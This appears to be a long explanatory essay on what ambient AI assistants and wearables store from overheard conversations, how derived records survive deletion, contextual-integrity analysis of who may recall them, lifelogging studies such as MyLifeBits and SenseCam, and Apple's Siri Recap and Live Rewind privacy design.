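# Retention and recall rules for what ambient AI assistants have seen and heard

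## What these assistants store and who may ask for it

An ambient AI assistant perceives its surroundings continuously or for long stretches, not only when someone addresses it. Smart speakers have kept a microphone open for years, but they wait for a wake word. Amazon says its Alexa devices check sound for the wake word's acoustic pattern and stream audio to the company's servers only after a match. An ambient assistant does not wait for a wake word, so anything it picks up while switched on can be used in a later answer.

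Siri Recap, a feature for the newest Apple Watches that was still in beta in early December 2026, takes notes on conversations through the day and turns them into short summaries. Bee, a wearable that Amazon owns, transcribes and summarizes what its wearer says and hears. The research system in *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) streams sound and about one video frame a second from Meta glasses to an AI model that can then shop, write email or switch on a lamp. Household devices are gaining cameras too. Amazon now sells an Echo Studio speaker that lets Alexa see what a person holds up to it (Popa, 2026, *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*).

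The owner is the person who sets up the device and controls its account, called the wearer if the device is worn on the body. A bystander is anyone else the device sees or hears, and most of the problems involve bystanders. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes wearing the watch over a long weekend with Siri Recap always on. It summarized a therapy session that Cox's partner was having, with specifics, and a barista's chat with other customers in a café, including details that Cox had not consciously heard.

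In a hypothetical case, Dana owns a device that listens in the kitchen. While Dana is upstairs, a guest, Chloe, tells Dana's partner Ben that she has begun medical treatment and plans to resign from her job. Neither of them speaks to the device. Dana, Ben, Chloe, Chloe's employer and a court later ask about the conversation. What should the device have kept, and what should it tell each of them?

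### Where one remark ends up

When Chloe makes the remark about resigning, the device first stores the sound in a buffer, short-lived storage that it continually overwrites. If the device keeps no other copy, the remark is gone almost as soon as she makes it.

A device may also save the audio as a recording, though some vendors now don't do this. Amazon states that Bee never stores audio, and Apple says the same about its watch. Meta keeps recordings of voice interactions with its AI glasses for up to a year unless the user deletes them sooner.

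Speech recognition then produces a transcript, which is smaller than the recording, easier to search and able to exist without it. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* lists voice recordings and their text transcripts as separate items that users can review and delete. The transcript is the first derived record, meaning a record made from the raw sound or images.

Next a language model reads the transcript and writes a summary, often with a list of extracted facts ("Chloe plans to resign"). The model wrote these sentences, not the people in the kitchen, and there can be many of them. When Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, ran a typical memory system over 2,795 turns of conversation, the model wrote 967 records. The model can also make mistakes. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, point out that a user can retry a wrong answer,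 but a false memory can affect the wearer and other people long after it was created.

To find the right note among thousands, memory systems usually build a search index out of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (384 of them in the experiments by Ameur and colleagues) that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If Dana asks whether any friends are changing jobs, the system computes an embedding of the question, finds the notes with the closest embeddings, and passes those notes to the language model, which writes the reply. A note can match even if it shares no words with the question. An attacker can largely reconstruct a text from its embedding, even though the numbers look meaningless to a human reader.

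Many assistants also keep a profile, a standing description of a person that the system builds mostly without being asked and consults in later conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information on file. Taheri and colleagues also interviewed 12 disabled adults about assistants that remember. One interviewee, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had started to treat a client's affairs as the interviewee's own. The same mistake in Dana's kitchen would put information about Chloe's treatment into Ben's profile.

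A remark can reach the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if the company trains on stored conversations. Ordinary use does not change the weights. Ohrimenko (2026) explains in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that the messages sit in separate storage and the system shows them to the model when needed. Removing information from the weights is a different problem, called machine unlearning.

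Finally, there are copies that few people think of as memory: logs, backups, and the free pages of a database, where deleted rows remain until new data overwrites them. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, a widely known open-source memory layer, and found that its delete operation writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

### Why deleting one copy leaves the rest

Consumer chatbots can already keep using facts that users have deleted. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the "Saved memories" of Microsoft's Copilot and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot agreed but later referred to the fact again, because it was still in the chat history. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts but keeps its own replies. If a user deletes the messages that mention living in Paris, later replies can still reveal the city. According to Ohrimenko, a message taints any other message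 the model writes with the first in its context, and the taint passes along the chain. Searching for "Paris" and deleting the matches therefore misses tainted messages that don't contain the word.

Ameur and colleagues measured how much information survives deletion. They planted 35 secrets, such as a new door code, in long two-person conversations, let a small language model write the memory, and then asked the system to forget the 35 messages. An attacker who obtained every file and the current encryption keys recovered all 35 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the forgotten message's key worked better, because it made the leftovers in free pages and old index files unreadable. The attacker still learned something about 22 of the secrets, because the model had copied them into summaries and facts that had their own keys. A larger model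 copied more faithfully, and with it 70 of 71 secrets survived ordinary deletion and 67 survived the deletion of individual keys. These were text conversations, and a door code is unusually easy to copy exactly. But an overheard remark passes through the same layers, and also leaves a transcript and perhaps a recording.

Linera, a scheme that Ameur and colleagues propose, fixes this by making the key to each derived record depend on the keys to everything the model had in view when it wrote that record. Destroying the key to Chloe's remark makes every summary derived from it unreadable, including the copies in last night's backup, without anyone having to find them. In the tests, the attacker then recovered nothing. But this also destroys what those summaries recorded from other remarks. If a record draws on *f* source remarks, and the user has a random share *p* of all remarks forgotten,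 the record survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Session summaries that also drew on earlier summaries had an average *f* of 181.5, so forgetting 1% of the remarks destroyed 73.0% of the derived records. When the model took its notes from windows of four remarks instead, *f* fell to 3.8 and the loss to 3.8%. The system can rebuild some of what it loses by summarizing the surviving remarks again, but the way an assistant takes notes seems to largely determine how well it can forget later.

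However an assistant stores its data, deleting a remark on request does not remove repetitions of it in other conversations or copies that left the system before the request. If Ben discusses Chloe's news with Dana the next evening, the device has a second record of it.

### Keeping and repeating

A retention rule decides what a device stores, in what form and for how long. A recall rule decides which of the stored information it may use or repeat, to whom and for what purpose. People use the word "forget" for limits on either storage or recall. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reserves "forgetting" for making a memory less likely to surface while some form of it remains in storage, and "deletion" for changing what remains in storage.

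Research on deletion also blurs the line between retention and recall rules. Ohrimenko counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer see it, even if the text physically remains. This is, in effect, a recall rule. Ameur and colleagues count it as deleted only if a thief with the whole disk learns nothing. Either kind of deletion protects against a nosy question from Dana, but only the second helps against a stolen laptop or a court order. A retention rule can also protect against theft and court orders. Apple can promise of its watch that "there is no recording to share, forward, or produce" because the watch never stores the sound. The weakness of retention rules is that the device also cannot give Ben what it never stored, though he may have good reason to want it. European law leans towards storing less through data minimization, the principle that an organization may collect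 and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

A requester is whoever asks for stored information. The owner is the most obvious requester, though perhaps not a very frequent one. When four of VisionClaw's developers wore their own system in daily life, recall made up 12% of their 555 interactions. Other members of the household also ask, and a bystander may too. The company behind the device is also a requester, even if it never puts a question to the assistant. At Meta, for instance, trained staff review stored voice recordings to improve the company's products. Taheri and colleagues found that people often have only one of these recipients in mind. Six of their interviewees thought of the helpful assistant and spoke freely, while three thought of the company and held back. Courts and police can demand records, and AI companies sometimes pass conversations to the authorities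 without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines this practice. An outsider, such as Chloe's employer, will usually have to get the information through one of these other requesters.

### Contextual integrity

The leading academic theory for judging such requests is contextual integrity, which the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum developed. As Nissenbaum (2019) puts it in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. It is not secrecy, and it is not control over one's data. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine, friendship or work. Five parameters describe it:

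- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the condition of transmission (Nissenbaum's term is "transmission principle"), such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion.

Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five, because a change in one is easy to miss. A street camera, for example, changes the condition of transmission even if nothing else changes, because people on a street can see who is looking at them but can't see who is watching through a camera. Defenders of the camera overlook this when they say that anyone could have seen the passers-by anyway. Memory makes the same kind of change. In the analysis by Taheri and colleagues, it turns a brief disclosure tied to one task into one that persists and is available everywhere.

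Nissenbaum's wording of contextual integrity accepts information flows that "at least do not contravene" the norms, so it would let an assistant give an answer that no custom covers. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), which built the theory into AI assistants that share information on a user's behalf, also requires at least one norm to allow the flow, which would block the same answer. The difference matters a lot for a device that has been in kitchens for only a year or two, because there is hardly any custom yet.

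Diamantis (2025) raises a related objection in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Under the theory, an analyst assessing a new technology finds an older setting that resembles it, borrows the norms of that setting, and then asks whether any departure from them serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. Dana's device could be compared to a diary, a tape recorder, or a housemate with a very good memory, and each comparison gives a different verdict. Diamantis expects that in court the party with the better lawyers, usually the company, will get to choose the comparison. This is a serious objection to contextual integrity as a legal standard, but a weaker one to using the five parameters to describe a request.

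### Five requests about one conversation

In the kitchen, Chloe was both subject and sender, and Ben was the recipient. The types of information were health and employment plans, and the condition was whatever confidence a guest places in a friend. When somebody asks the device, Chloe is still the subject, but the sender is now a machine on Dana's account. The recipient, the types of information and the condition depend on who asks.

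| Who asks | Recipient's role | Type of information | Condition of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Owner, absent from the room | Anything Dana missed | Control of the account |
| Ben | The person Chloe told | Probably a detail, such as a date | Chloe's confidence in him |
| Chloe | Subject, with no account | Everything the device holds about her | Her own interest in the record |
| Employer | Outsider with power over her job | Mainly the resignation | None that Chloe agreed to |
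| Court | Public authority | Whatever bears on the case | Legal compulsion |

Dana has the best claim if access depends on who owns the device, but a weaker one if it depends on the circumstances of the original conversation. Couples often share what friends tell them, and Chloe may have assumed Ben would tell Dana, or she may have waited to speak until Dana went upstairs. Either way, the custom allows Ben to tell Dana, using his judgment about what to leave out, whereas here the device would be telling her in his place.

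Even though Ben already knows the information, the device has to establish that he is the one asking, and everyone in the kitchen can hear a spoken answer.

Chloe has a strong claim to the records because they are about her, but half of the conversation was Ben's, and he may have answered her news with some of his own. The device must also recognize Chloe to find her records, which may mean storing the voiceprint of a guest who never consented.

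The two types of information differ when the employer asks for them, because Chloe will presumably tell the employer about the resignation at a time of her choosing but may never mention the treatment. Even a refusal can reveal that the device has information about Chloe, if it declines to discuss her but reports that it has nothing on anyone else.

The court can compel disclosure of what was said in confidence. It can also bypass the assistant by ordering Dana or the company to hand over the files. A recall rule that kept the conversation from Dana and the employer may then offer little protection, and what the court receives depends on which of the layers still exist.

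## What lifelogging experiments found about keeping everything

The more useful a complete record would be, the more Ben loses if the device in Dana's kitchen stores less. About twenty-five years ago, researchers began testing how useful such records are with lifelogs, digital archives of as much of one person's life as possible.

### The argument for total capture

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, began scanning his papers in 1998 to get rid of the clutter. By around 2001, according to Microsoft (2009), he had hundreds of thousands of files and could not do much with them. Bell and his colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder therefore built a database for the files, MyLifeBits. They then wrote software that added every web page Bell visited, his instant messages and phone calls, and a log of his mouse and keyboard activity. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006), in *MyLifeBits*,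 counted 245,371 items totaling 107.6 gigabytes in the archive in November 2005, including 97,271 emails and 70,918 web pages.

They argued that nobody can predict which old bill or business card will matter, so "the easiest and safest thing is to simply keep it all". They wrote, "We never regret capturing; but we often regret not capturing more." Storage was getting cheap enough to allow this. An archive that grows by one gigabyte a month reaches 960 gigabytes after 80 years, which just fits on a one-terabyte disk, though they admitted that regular video recording would need more space. They also argued that each kind of data makes the other kinds easier to find. Someone who remembers nothing about a document except having read it on a trip to Boston can find the day in the location log and then see which files were open.

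The same article contains some of the better evidence against them. The collection had grown so large that its owner could not remember much of what was in it and would never search for most of it. Their remedy was a screen saver that showed random photos and clips, because they had almost never watched their videos before.

Bell and Gemmell made the case for lifelogging to a wider public in their 2009 book *Total Recall*. But in an interview with Knies, also titled *Total Recall*, Bell said that he and Gemmell didn't record their daily activities with a wearable camera and didn't really advocate recording everything one sees. The research project had already ended in 2007 because, Bell explains, Microsoft changed its product plans and would not have the database the team thought it needed. By 2016 Bell had given up lifelogging. In CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016), he says that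 it "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life", although he thought artificial intelligence and cheaper storage might change that. This is only one person's verdict, but few people have had a fuller archive or such close access to its programmers.

### How SenseCam chose its pictures

Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, began developing SenseCam, the wearable camera that Bell didn't wear every day, in 2003. It hangs from the neck and has a wide-angle lens and no viewfinder. According to *SenseCam* (Hodges, Berry and Wood, 2011), the camera takes a picture every 30 seconds by default. It takes an extra one when the light changes sharply, which often means that the wearer has walked into another room. In an early version, the light had to double or halve within a second. The camera also takes a picture if it is still and its infrared sensor detects a person passing,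 or if the wearer presses the shutter button.

Bystanders can set off the camera's infrared trigger, but the wearer controls the privacy button, which stops the camera for about four minutes. A beep warns the wearer 15 seconds before the camera starts again.

Hodges, Williams and colleagues (2006), in *SenseCam*, rejected having the camera shoot continuously and choosing the best pictures afterwards. This would have used much more power and memory, and they felt that a picture every half minute would worry people less. So the device that made total capture famous had a fairly strict retention rule from the start. It recorded no sound in the trials and kept almost nothing of what happened between pictures.

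### A patient with amnesia

The most striking evidence that such pictures help memory comes from one patient, 63-year-old Mrs B. Brain inflammation had damaged her hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. She typically remembered nothing of an event a week later.

Mrs B wore SenseCam to events she particularly wanted to remember. Her husband wrote down the key points of each event, such as the ferry, the taxi and lunch. The next day he asked what she remembered and scored her on the percentage of his points she recalled. The couple then went through the pictures together, up to three times, and talked about them. They repeated the test and the review every two days for two weeks or more. They did this for nine events over three months, and on average her recall of an event nearly tripled during the two weeks.

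The couple then went a month without viewing the pictures or discussing the events, and Mrs B still remembered a good deal. They repeated this with gaps of two and three months, reviewing the pictures once before each gap. At the final test she recalled 76% of the key points, though some of the events were by then 11 months old. She also remembered things that no picture showed, such as somebody being rude to her or the food tasting bad.

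For comparison, the couple used no memory aid for two events, and within five days Mrs B recalled nothing of them, even though her husband reminded her every couple of days. For three other events he kept a detailed written diary. Rereading it kept her recall roughly steady, but after a month without it she had lost the memories. Berry, Kapur and colleagues report in *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* that her recall was about 80% after viewing pictures and about 49% after using the diary.

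In *The Neural Basis of Effective Memory Therapy*, Berry, Hampshire and colleagues later repeated a version of the comparison with a brain scanner and again found a substantial improvement, this time four and a half weeks after the event. According to *A Memorable Device*, Mrs B recognized about 90% of the images from an event she had studied in pictures and 50% from one she had studied in the diary. But testing her with pictures may have favored the event she had studied in pictures.

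The effect is large, but the trial had only one participant, and her husband chose the questions, marked the answers and knew which method he was testing. More importantly for ambient assistants, Mrs B recorded a few chosen events rather than everything, then reviewed them many times with someone who had usually been there. The trial is good evidence for that practice but provides little evidence about the value of a record that nobody reviews.

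There is one argument for keeping a lot of detail within an event. In 2011 Hodges and colleagues noted that the picture that brings a memory back often shows something trivial, and that an outsider wouldn't guess its importance. They suggested that patients should see all of their pictures, because somebody who selects the "important" ones might well remove the one that triggers the memory.

### What healthy people remembered and what they inferred

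In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) tested SenseCam on 19 undergraduates who, like most owners of ambient assistants, did not have amnesia. Each student wore the camera for eight hours on two consecutive days, and the days just before and after served as controls. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day, about one every 45 seconds, and the students took others by pressing the button.

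Three days later, and again after about ten days, the students had two minutes to write down what they had done in one half of a day. They marked each event as remembered if they could re-experience it in the mind's eye, as known if they inferred that it must have happened, or as a guess. For example, a student who has a music lesson every Tuesday can know that there was one last Tuesday without remembering it. The students then put ten pictures in order and had two more minutes to add to their account. For control days, the pictures came from another student's camera. After the first results came in, the researchers managed to retest ten of the students at four months.

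Seeing their own pictures helped the students remember more events. Pictures the camera took automatically helped more than those the students took deliberately, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. This result supports Bell and Gemmell, since it suggests that people are not very good at choosing what to record.

The number of extra events that the students remembered appeared to fall between three days and four months, although the decline narrowly missed statistical significance (p < .07). The number they could infer from their own pictures stayed about the same, while the number they could infer from other people's pictures dropped. If the pattern is real, owners increasingly use an old lifelog to work out what happened, much as a stranger might, but with the advantage of knowing their own habits, friends and usual haunts. That advantage is considerable, since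 the students could put their own pictures in order but did no better than chance with another student's.

Wearing the camera also improved recall, even before the students had seen any pictures. People had commented on it, and the students remembered the comments. The researchers call this a flaw in the design, because wearing a strange object around one's neck makes a day more memorable. They also could not check whether the events that students reported had happened. Only ten students were tested at four months, and they had already seen the pictures by then, so the study supports a modest benefit over months but provides little evidence about years.

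### Which objections survive language models

In 2010 Sellen and Steve Whittaker published a critique of total capture. As Xconomy's *Microsoft’s Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010) reports, they listed five things that a lifelog might help people do:

- recollect an experience, for instance to find a lost object;
- reminisce about it for pleasure;
- retrieve a document;
- reflect on patterns in their lives;
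- remember what they intend to do.

Sellen and Whittaker found little evidence that lifelogs helped with any of these. They wrote that SenseCam's benefit for recollection dropped rapidly after three months, a stronger claim than the student data support. But much of their argument relied on other observations. People rarely opened the digital archives they already had, and better search tools had not consistently made them search more. People also tended to trust their own memory when it felt good enough, and would accept a less accurate answer if it came faster. A huge archive was also a burden to manage. Sellen and Whittaker concluded that designers should find out where human memory is weak and record for those situations.

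The objection about the burden is now much weaker. Bell had to label his old photographs before he could use them, but an ambient assistant transcribes and summarizes without help and can find a note by its meaning. Aeon's *If memory is precious to you then go ahead and record everything!* defends lifelogging on the grounds that software can transcribe, tag and condense the record, so nobody has to watch a lifetime of footage. Asking a question aloud is also quick, which partly answers the objection about speed.

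It is much less clear that people will use the record. VisionClaw's developers used their own system for recall, but Sellen and Whittaker had already complained that the people who used total capture were often those who had built it. Counting recall requests also doesn't show whether the answers helped anybody remember more or make a better decision.

Their central objection was that a lifelog stores cues rather than experiences, and language models may have made this problem worse. A SenseCam picture could bring back a feeling or a conversation that it didn't show. An AI summary is closer to the written diary that helped Mrs B so little in the long run, and the model will tend to leave out the trivial details that seem to work best as cues. These trials didn't compare pictures with AI summaries, so this is a guess, but it is worth testing for anyone who expects an assistant to preserve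 their memories.

An assistant's answer mainly supplies knowledge in Sellen's sense, which is often enough. If Ben wants the date of Chloe's first appointment so that he can drive her there, he doesn't need to relive the conversation. But students who inferred something from a photo did so themselves and could look at the photo again. Ben gets the model's inference, and he can't check it if the device has discarded the sound.

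People also seem to have more trouble remembering what they meant to do than what they have done. An assistant could help a lot with this while keeping very little. To remind Ben about the drive, it needs only the date, the place and his promise, not the diagnosis, the resignation or the rest of the evening. For this use, selective recording looks better than total capture even if storage is free and search is perfect.

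### What lifeloggers held back

The Personal Audio Loop, an early wearable memory aid from the mid-2000s, kept only recent sound in a rolling buffer so that the wearer could replay something they had just missed. Apple's watch now works from a buffer of only 15 seconds. A wearer can use a buffer to recover a name they didn't catch, but not to find out what a friend said last month.

In a 2014 field study by Hoyle and colleagues, 36 people wore an automatic camera for a week, decided for themselves what to withhold, and answered questions about the pictures. Some preferred to control the camera on the spot because going through everything later was too much work. Whether a picture was sensitive depended on the time, the place, and the people and objects in it, so a list of forbidden subjects would have missed some of what the wearers wanted to withhold. The wearers also worried about bystanders,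 even though bystanders almost never objected.

The lack of objections is hard to interpret. Nobody raised any particular privacy concern in Mrs B's trial either, but Hodges and colleagues acknowledge that many of the people in her pictures probably didn't know about the camera. They thought its low resolution and slow capture rate would ease such concerns, and left a proper investigation for later. A device that transcribes speech has little equivalent to either feature.

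On-the-spot control also assumes that the person who controls the device is there, which is true of a camera worn around the neck. But Dana, the only person who knows the settings, is upstairs when Chloe starts talking in the kitchen, so she doesn't know there is anything to pause. Ben could switch the device off if he thinks of it and Dana has shown him how.

### The argument for forgetting

Other critics think a complete record would be harmful even if it worked perfectly. The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made this argument in *Delete*, which appeared in the same year as *Total Recall*, and Blanchette reviewed the two books together. One of Mayer-Schönberger's two main worries is that institutions that keep complete records gain power over individuals, who start to censor themselves because a small act of deviance might damage them decades later. The other is that people generalize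 by forgetting particulars, so somebody who faces the past in full detail may find it harder to decide and act in the present.

Mayer-Schönberger proposes giving files an expiry date. Whenever people save a file, the computer would make them enter how long to keep it, just as it makes them choose a name. The computer would delete expired files, and having to choose a date would also remind people that information loses its value.

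Ariadne's *Book Review* doubts that users would bother to set expiry dates, however simple the interface. It is also scornful of a more ambitious version, in which a camera wirelessly reads its subjects' data and attaches an expiry date to the photo. For an ambient assistant, the first doubt rules out asking about each item, because nobody will choose dates for hundreds of notes that a model wrote overnight. It is a weaker objection to a default date that the device applies automatically. The camera idea is impractical, but it gives bystanders a say, which the simpler version does not. Any expiry date also has to cover derived records, or Chloe's remark will expire while the summary of it remains.

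The law already requires some forgetting. Blanchette notes that some rules seal juvenile criminal records or remove old bankruptcies from credit reports so that people can take part in economic and social life again. Companies also destroy records under detailed retention schedules. Bell could not see how these schedules would survive the digital age.

Allen (2008), in *Dredging Up the Past*, warns that lifeloggers may overvalue passing details, and that their records could be used for emotional blackmail, prosecution and social control by government. Allen found no meaningful limits on these uses in existing privacy law. Dodge and Kitchin (2007), in *Outlines of a world coming into existence*, examine what happens when people record themselves and each other, on top of existing monitoring by governments and companies. An earlier version of their paper, *The ethics of forgetting in an age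 of pervasive computing*, compares the result to a panopticon (a prison in which inmates never know when a guard is watching) that people would carry with them. It calls for developers to build forgetting into the technology from the start.

Gemmell disagreed with people who think forgetting is healthy, calling forgetting "really a bug in human memory, not a feature". Gemmell said a parent with a record of time spent with a daughter could see what went wrong and do better. Bell conceded that the truth may be painful but insisted that "better memory is really better". He responded to the worry about surveillance by saying that millions of private people would own the recorders and no central authority would control them. Bell and Gemmell also meant the archive to be private. Knies reports their interest in a "Swiss data bank", storage so secure that the owner could plausibly deny that particular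 records exist.

None of the memory trials tested whether forgetting is good for people, so the dispute about the owner's own past remains largely philosophical. A competent adult who wants a complete diary has a decent claim to keep one, whatever the psychological risks. Blanchette criticizes both books for taking the accuracy of the digital record for granted, when every archive depends on what somebody chose to capture, at what resolution and under which labels. This criticism applies even more strongly to a record that a language model has paraphrased.

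The total-capture reply is much weaker for bystanders. Spreading the recorders among millions of owners doesn't help Chloe, who is worried about her employer, and possibly Dana, rather than a central authority. The Swiss data bank is in effect a recall rule that lets only the owner query the recordings. It might keep Chloe's news from her employer, but it would give Dana, as the owner, the whole conversation.

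## Apple's Siri Recap and Live Rewind, which discard sound and keep text

Apple's newest watches discard sound almost at once and keep a short text, whereas Bell and Gemmell wanted to keep everything and store it securely. Live Rewind shows the wearer a word-for-word transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech, and Siri Recap writes summaries of conversations through the day. Both features run only on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, which Apple announced in September 2026, and stay off until the wearer turns them on.

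Apple has published an 11-page privacy paper and a shorter support document that together give enough detail to trace a remark from the microphone to the stored summary. Suppose Ben is wearing one of these watches, with Siri Recap on, when Chloe tells him about her treatment and her job.

### From the microphone to the summary

The watch first runs a small AI model that detects whether people are talking nearby. The model doesn't transcribe anything, according to the privacy paper excerpted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*. If the model detects a conversation, the watch sends sound to a buffer in the Secure Exclave, a hardware-isolated compartment of its chip. Apple says the operating system, the apps, the wearer and Apple itself can't access this sound.

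The watch then encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching compartment in Ben's iPhone. Fortuna (2026), who extracts data from Apple devices for a living and has read the privacy paper closely, writes in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* that the watch uses a dedicated channel on top of the ordinary Bluetooth connection. The phone decrypts and transcribes the sound inside its compartment. Another model condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation. Both devices delete the sound.

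Apple says Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", which is slightly imprecise. The phone does make a full transcript of what Chloe said, but it never shows it to Ben and doesn't keep it.

The condensed text goes to Private Cloud Compute, the servers where Apple runs its larger AI models on users' data. According to Fortuna, the phone also sends what is playing, calendar entries and rough labels for places, such as "home" or "grocery store", as context, but no GPS coordinates. A model on the servers writes the recap, with a title, a summary and key points. Apple says the servers keep nothing afterwards and invites outside experts to check this. Ben's devices store the recap in the Siri app and sync it through iCloud with end-to-end encryption, so Apple doesn't hold the keys.

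By this point Chloe's voice, most of her exact words and any sign that she was upset are gone. But Apple designed the condensing step to keep the topics, which are what Chloe would mind other people knowing.

To use Live Rewind, Ben double-presses the Digital Crown, the knob on the side of the watch. The phone then transcribes the last 15 seconds of audio from the buffer, and the watch displays the text. Nothing goes to Apple's servers unless Ben saves the snippet or asks Siri about it.

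### How long each record lasts

| Record | Location | When it disappears | What makes it last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound for Live Rewind | Buffer on the watch | After about 15 seconds, as new sound replaces it | Nothing |
| Sound and full transcript for Siri Recap | Isolated compartments of the watch and phone | Once the devices have processed them | Nothing |
| Condensed text | Private Cloud Compute | Once the servers have returned the recap | Nothing |
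| Live Rewind snippet | Watch | About 30 seconds after the display dims | Saving it, or asking Siri about it |
| Recap | Siri app | After up to 7 days, if automatic deletion is set | Saving it |
| Saved recap or snippet | Siri app | When the wearer deletes it | It has no time limit |

The seven-day limit works like an automatic version of Mayer-Schönberger's expiry date. It applies to the text derived from the sound, which is the only lasting record the watch makes.

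It isn't entirely clear whether the limit applies by default. Apple writes in a heading that data "auto-deletes if you take no action", but below it writes only that recaps "can be set to" delete themselves. Snell (2026), in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, writes that recaps the wearer doesn't use are deleted after seven days. Snell is probably describing the default, but Apple's wording suggests that the wearer has some choice.

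The watch also makes it easy to turn short-lived text into a lasting record. Asking Siri about a Live Rewind snippet has the same effect as saving it. If Ben double-presses the crown because he missed the name of Chloe's medicine, and then asks Siri what the medicine is for, the text stays in the Siri app until he deletes it instead of vanishing within a minute or so. He may not realize that asking a question keeps the text. With Siri Recap, the phone sends a reminder every evening about the day's recaps, which is a convenient time to save some of them.

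Wearers can also export recaps to Notes, Journal and other apps. Apple says deleting a recap removes it from all of the wearer's synced devices, but it doesn't say this about exported copies. An exported copy presumably lasts as long as the app holding it allows, so the seven-day limit wouldn't apply to it.

### What the people nearby get

Apple lists several protections for bystanders, and the best known is that neither feature labels speakers. A recap doesn't attribute anything to Chloe, or even to "Speaker A". But if Ben says "Chloe, have you told them yet?", her name may appear in the recap, because Apple omits speaker labels but doesn't remove names that people say aloud. Ben wouldn't need the name, since he knows who was in his kitchen that evening. Leaving out labels mainly protects Chloe from a stranger who finds the recap and knows nothing about Ben's friends.

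Without a record of who said what, an assistant also can't follow some better rules, such as withholding Chloe's remarks from Dana or deleting them at Chloe's request. Someone who reads that "a treatment begins next month" may not be able to tell whether Ben or Chloe is ill.

A second group of protections gives people notice. When a wearer uses Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and fills its display with an animation. The chime comes after people nearby have spoken, so they can ask the wearer what he is doing but can't use the chime to decide whether to speak. Nick Heer, quoted in *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), suspected that the watch listens all along and gives the signal only when the wearer asks for the text. Apple's description of the constantly overwritten buffer supports this.

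Siri Recap doesn't chime for each conversation. The watch notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, but, as Fortuna points out, nobody else can see the schedule. Live Rewind alerts the room even though it normally discards its text within a minute or so, while Siri Recap can keep notes for a week without such an alert. A chime before every conversation would probably be unbearable, but a visible symbol on the watch while Siri Recap is on would barely inconvenience the wearer.

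Apple also designed recaps to leave out certain content, including financial data, government identity numbers, authentication data such as passwords, some personal identifiers, hateful language and the promotion of self-harm. Apple warns that the filter may miss things, but the larger problem for Chloe is that the list doesn't mention health or employment. The exclusions seem aimed more at identity theft and harmful content than at breaches of confidence. The recap would probably omit Chloe's bank details if she read them out, but include her treatment and her resignation.

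Putting the features on a watch adds another protection. John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes defending Apple, argues that nobody should be able to hide a phone in a conference room and collect summaries of meetings they didn't attend. A watch that listens only while it is unlocked on the wearer's wrist prevents this. If Gruber is right, anyone who receives a recap was at least within earshot of the conversation, unlike Dana, who was upstairs. That is an advantage over a device that sits in the kitchen, although the speaker may not have meant to tell everyone within earshot.

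Everything else depends on the wearer. Apple asks wearers to "consider those around you" when a conversation might be private, but doesn't tell them to ask permission. Plaud, another maker of AI recorders, tells its users to get any consent the law requires, according to Fortuna. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman finds Apple's privacy engineering well thought out, but considers the need for Apple's warning the surest sign that the company shouldn't release the features in their present form. Apple also bars people under 18 from using the features, but this doesn't protect a child who is talking near an adult's watch.

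### What testers found

In Cox's test, the most detailed so far, the watch summarized a therapy session that Cox's partner was having and parts of a phone call that the partner took in another room. While Cox sat typing in the corner of a café, it summarized other customers' conversations, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. It also summarized Cox's chat with the barista, who didn't know it was listening.

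Apple says that Siri Recap uses signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are "to prioritize conversations that you're participating in" over those of people passing by. Cox concludes that this doesn't happen in practice.

The result may come from the design as much as from a fault in the beta software. Prioritizing the wearer's conversation helps when two conversations compete, but someone typing alone isn't in one. Apple also says that the feature summarizes the conversation most audible to the wearer, such as a lecturer speaking in an otherwise quiet room. Because the wearer is silent in that case too, a barista who talks clearly for several minutes looks much like a lecturer by these criteria. Snell describes the first model on the watch as checking whether the wearer is part of the conversation, but the passage that 9to5Mac quotes from Apple's paper mentions only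 detecting nearby speech.

Siri Recap pauses when the wearer is listening to something through headphones paired with the watch or phone, or is using noise cancellation on Apple's earphones. This keeps the wearer's podcasts and calls out of the recaps, but does not exclude a call that somebody else takes on another phone.

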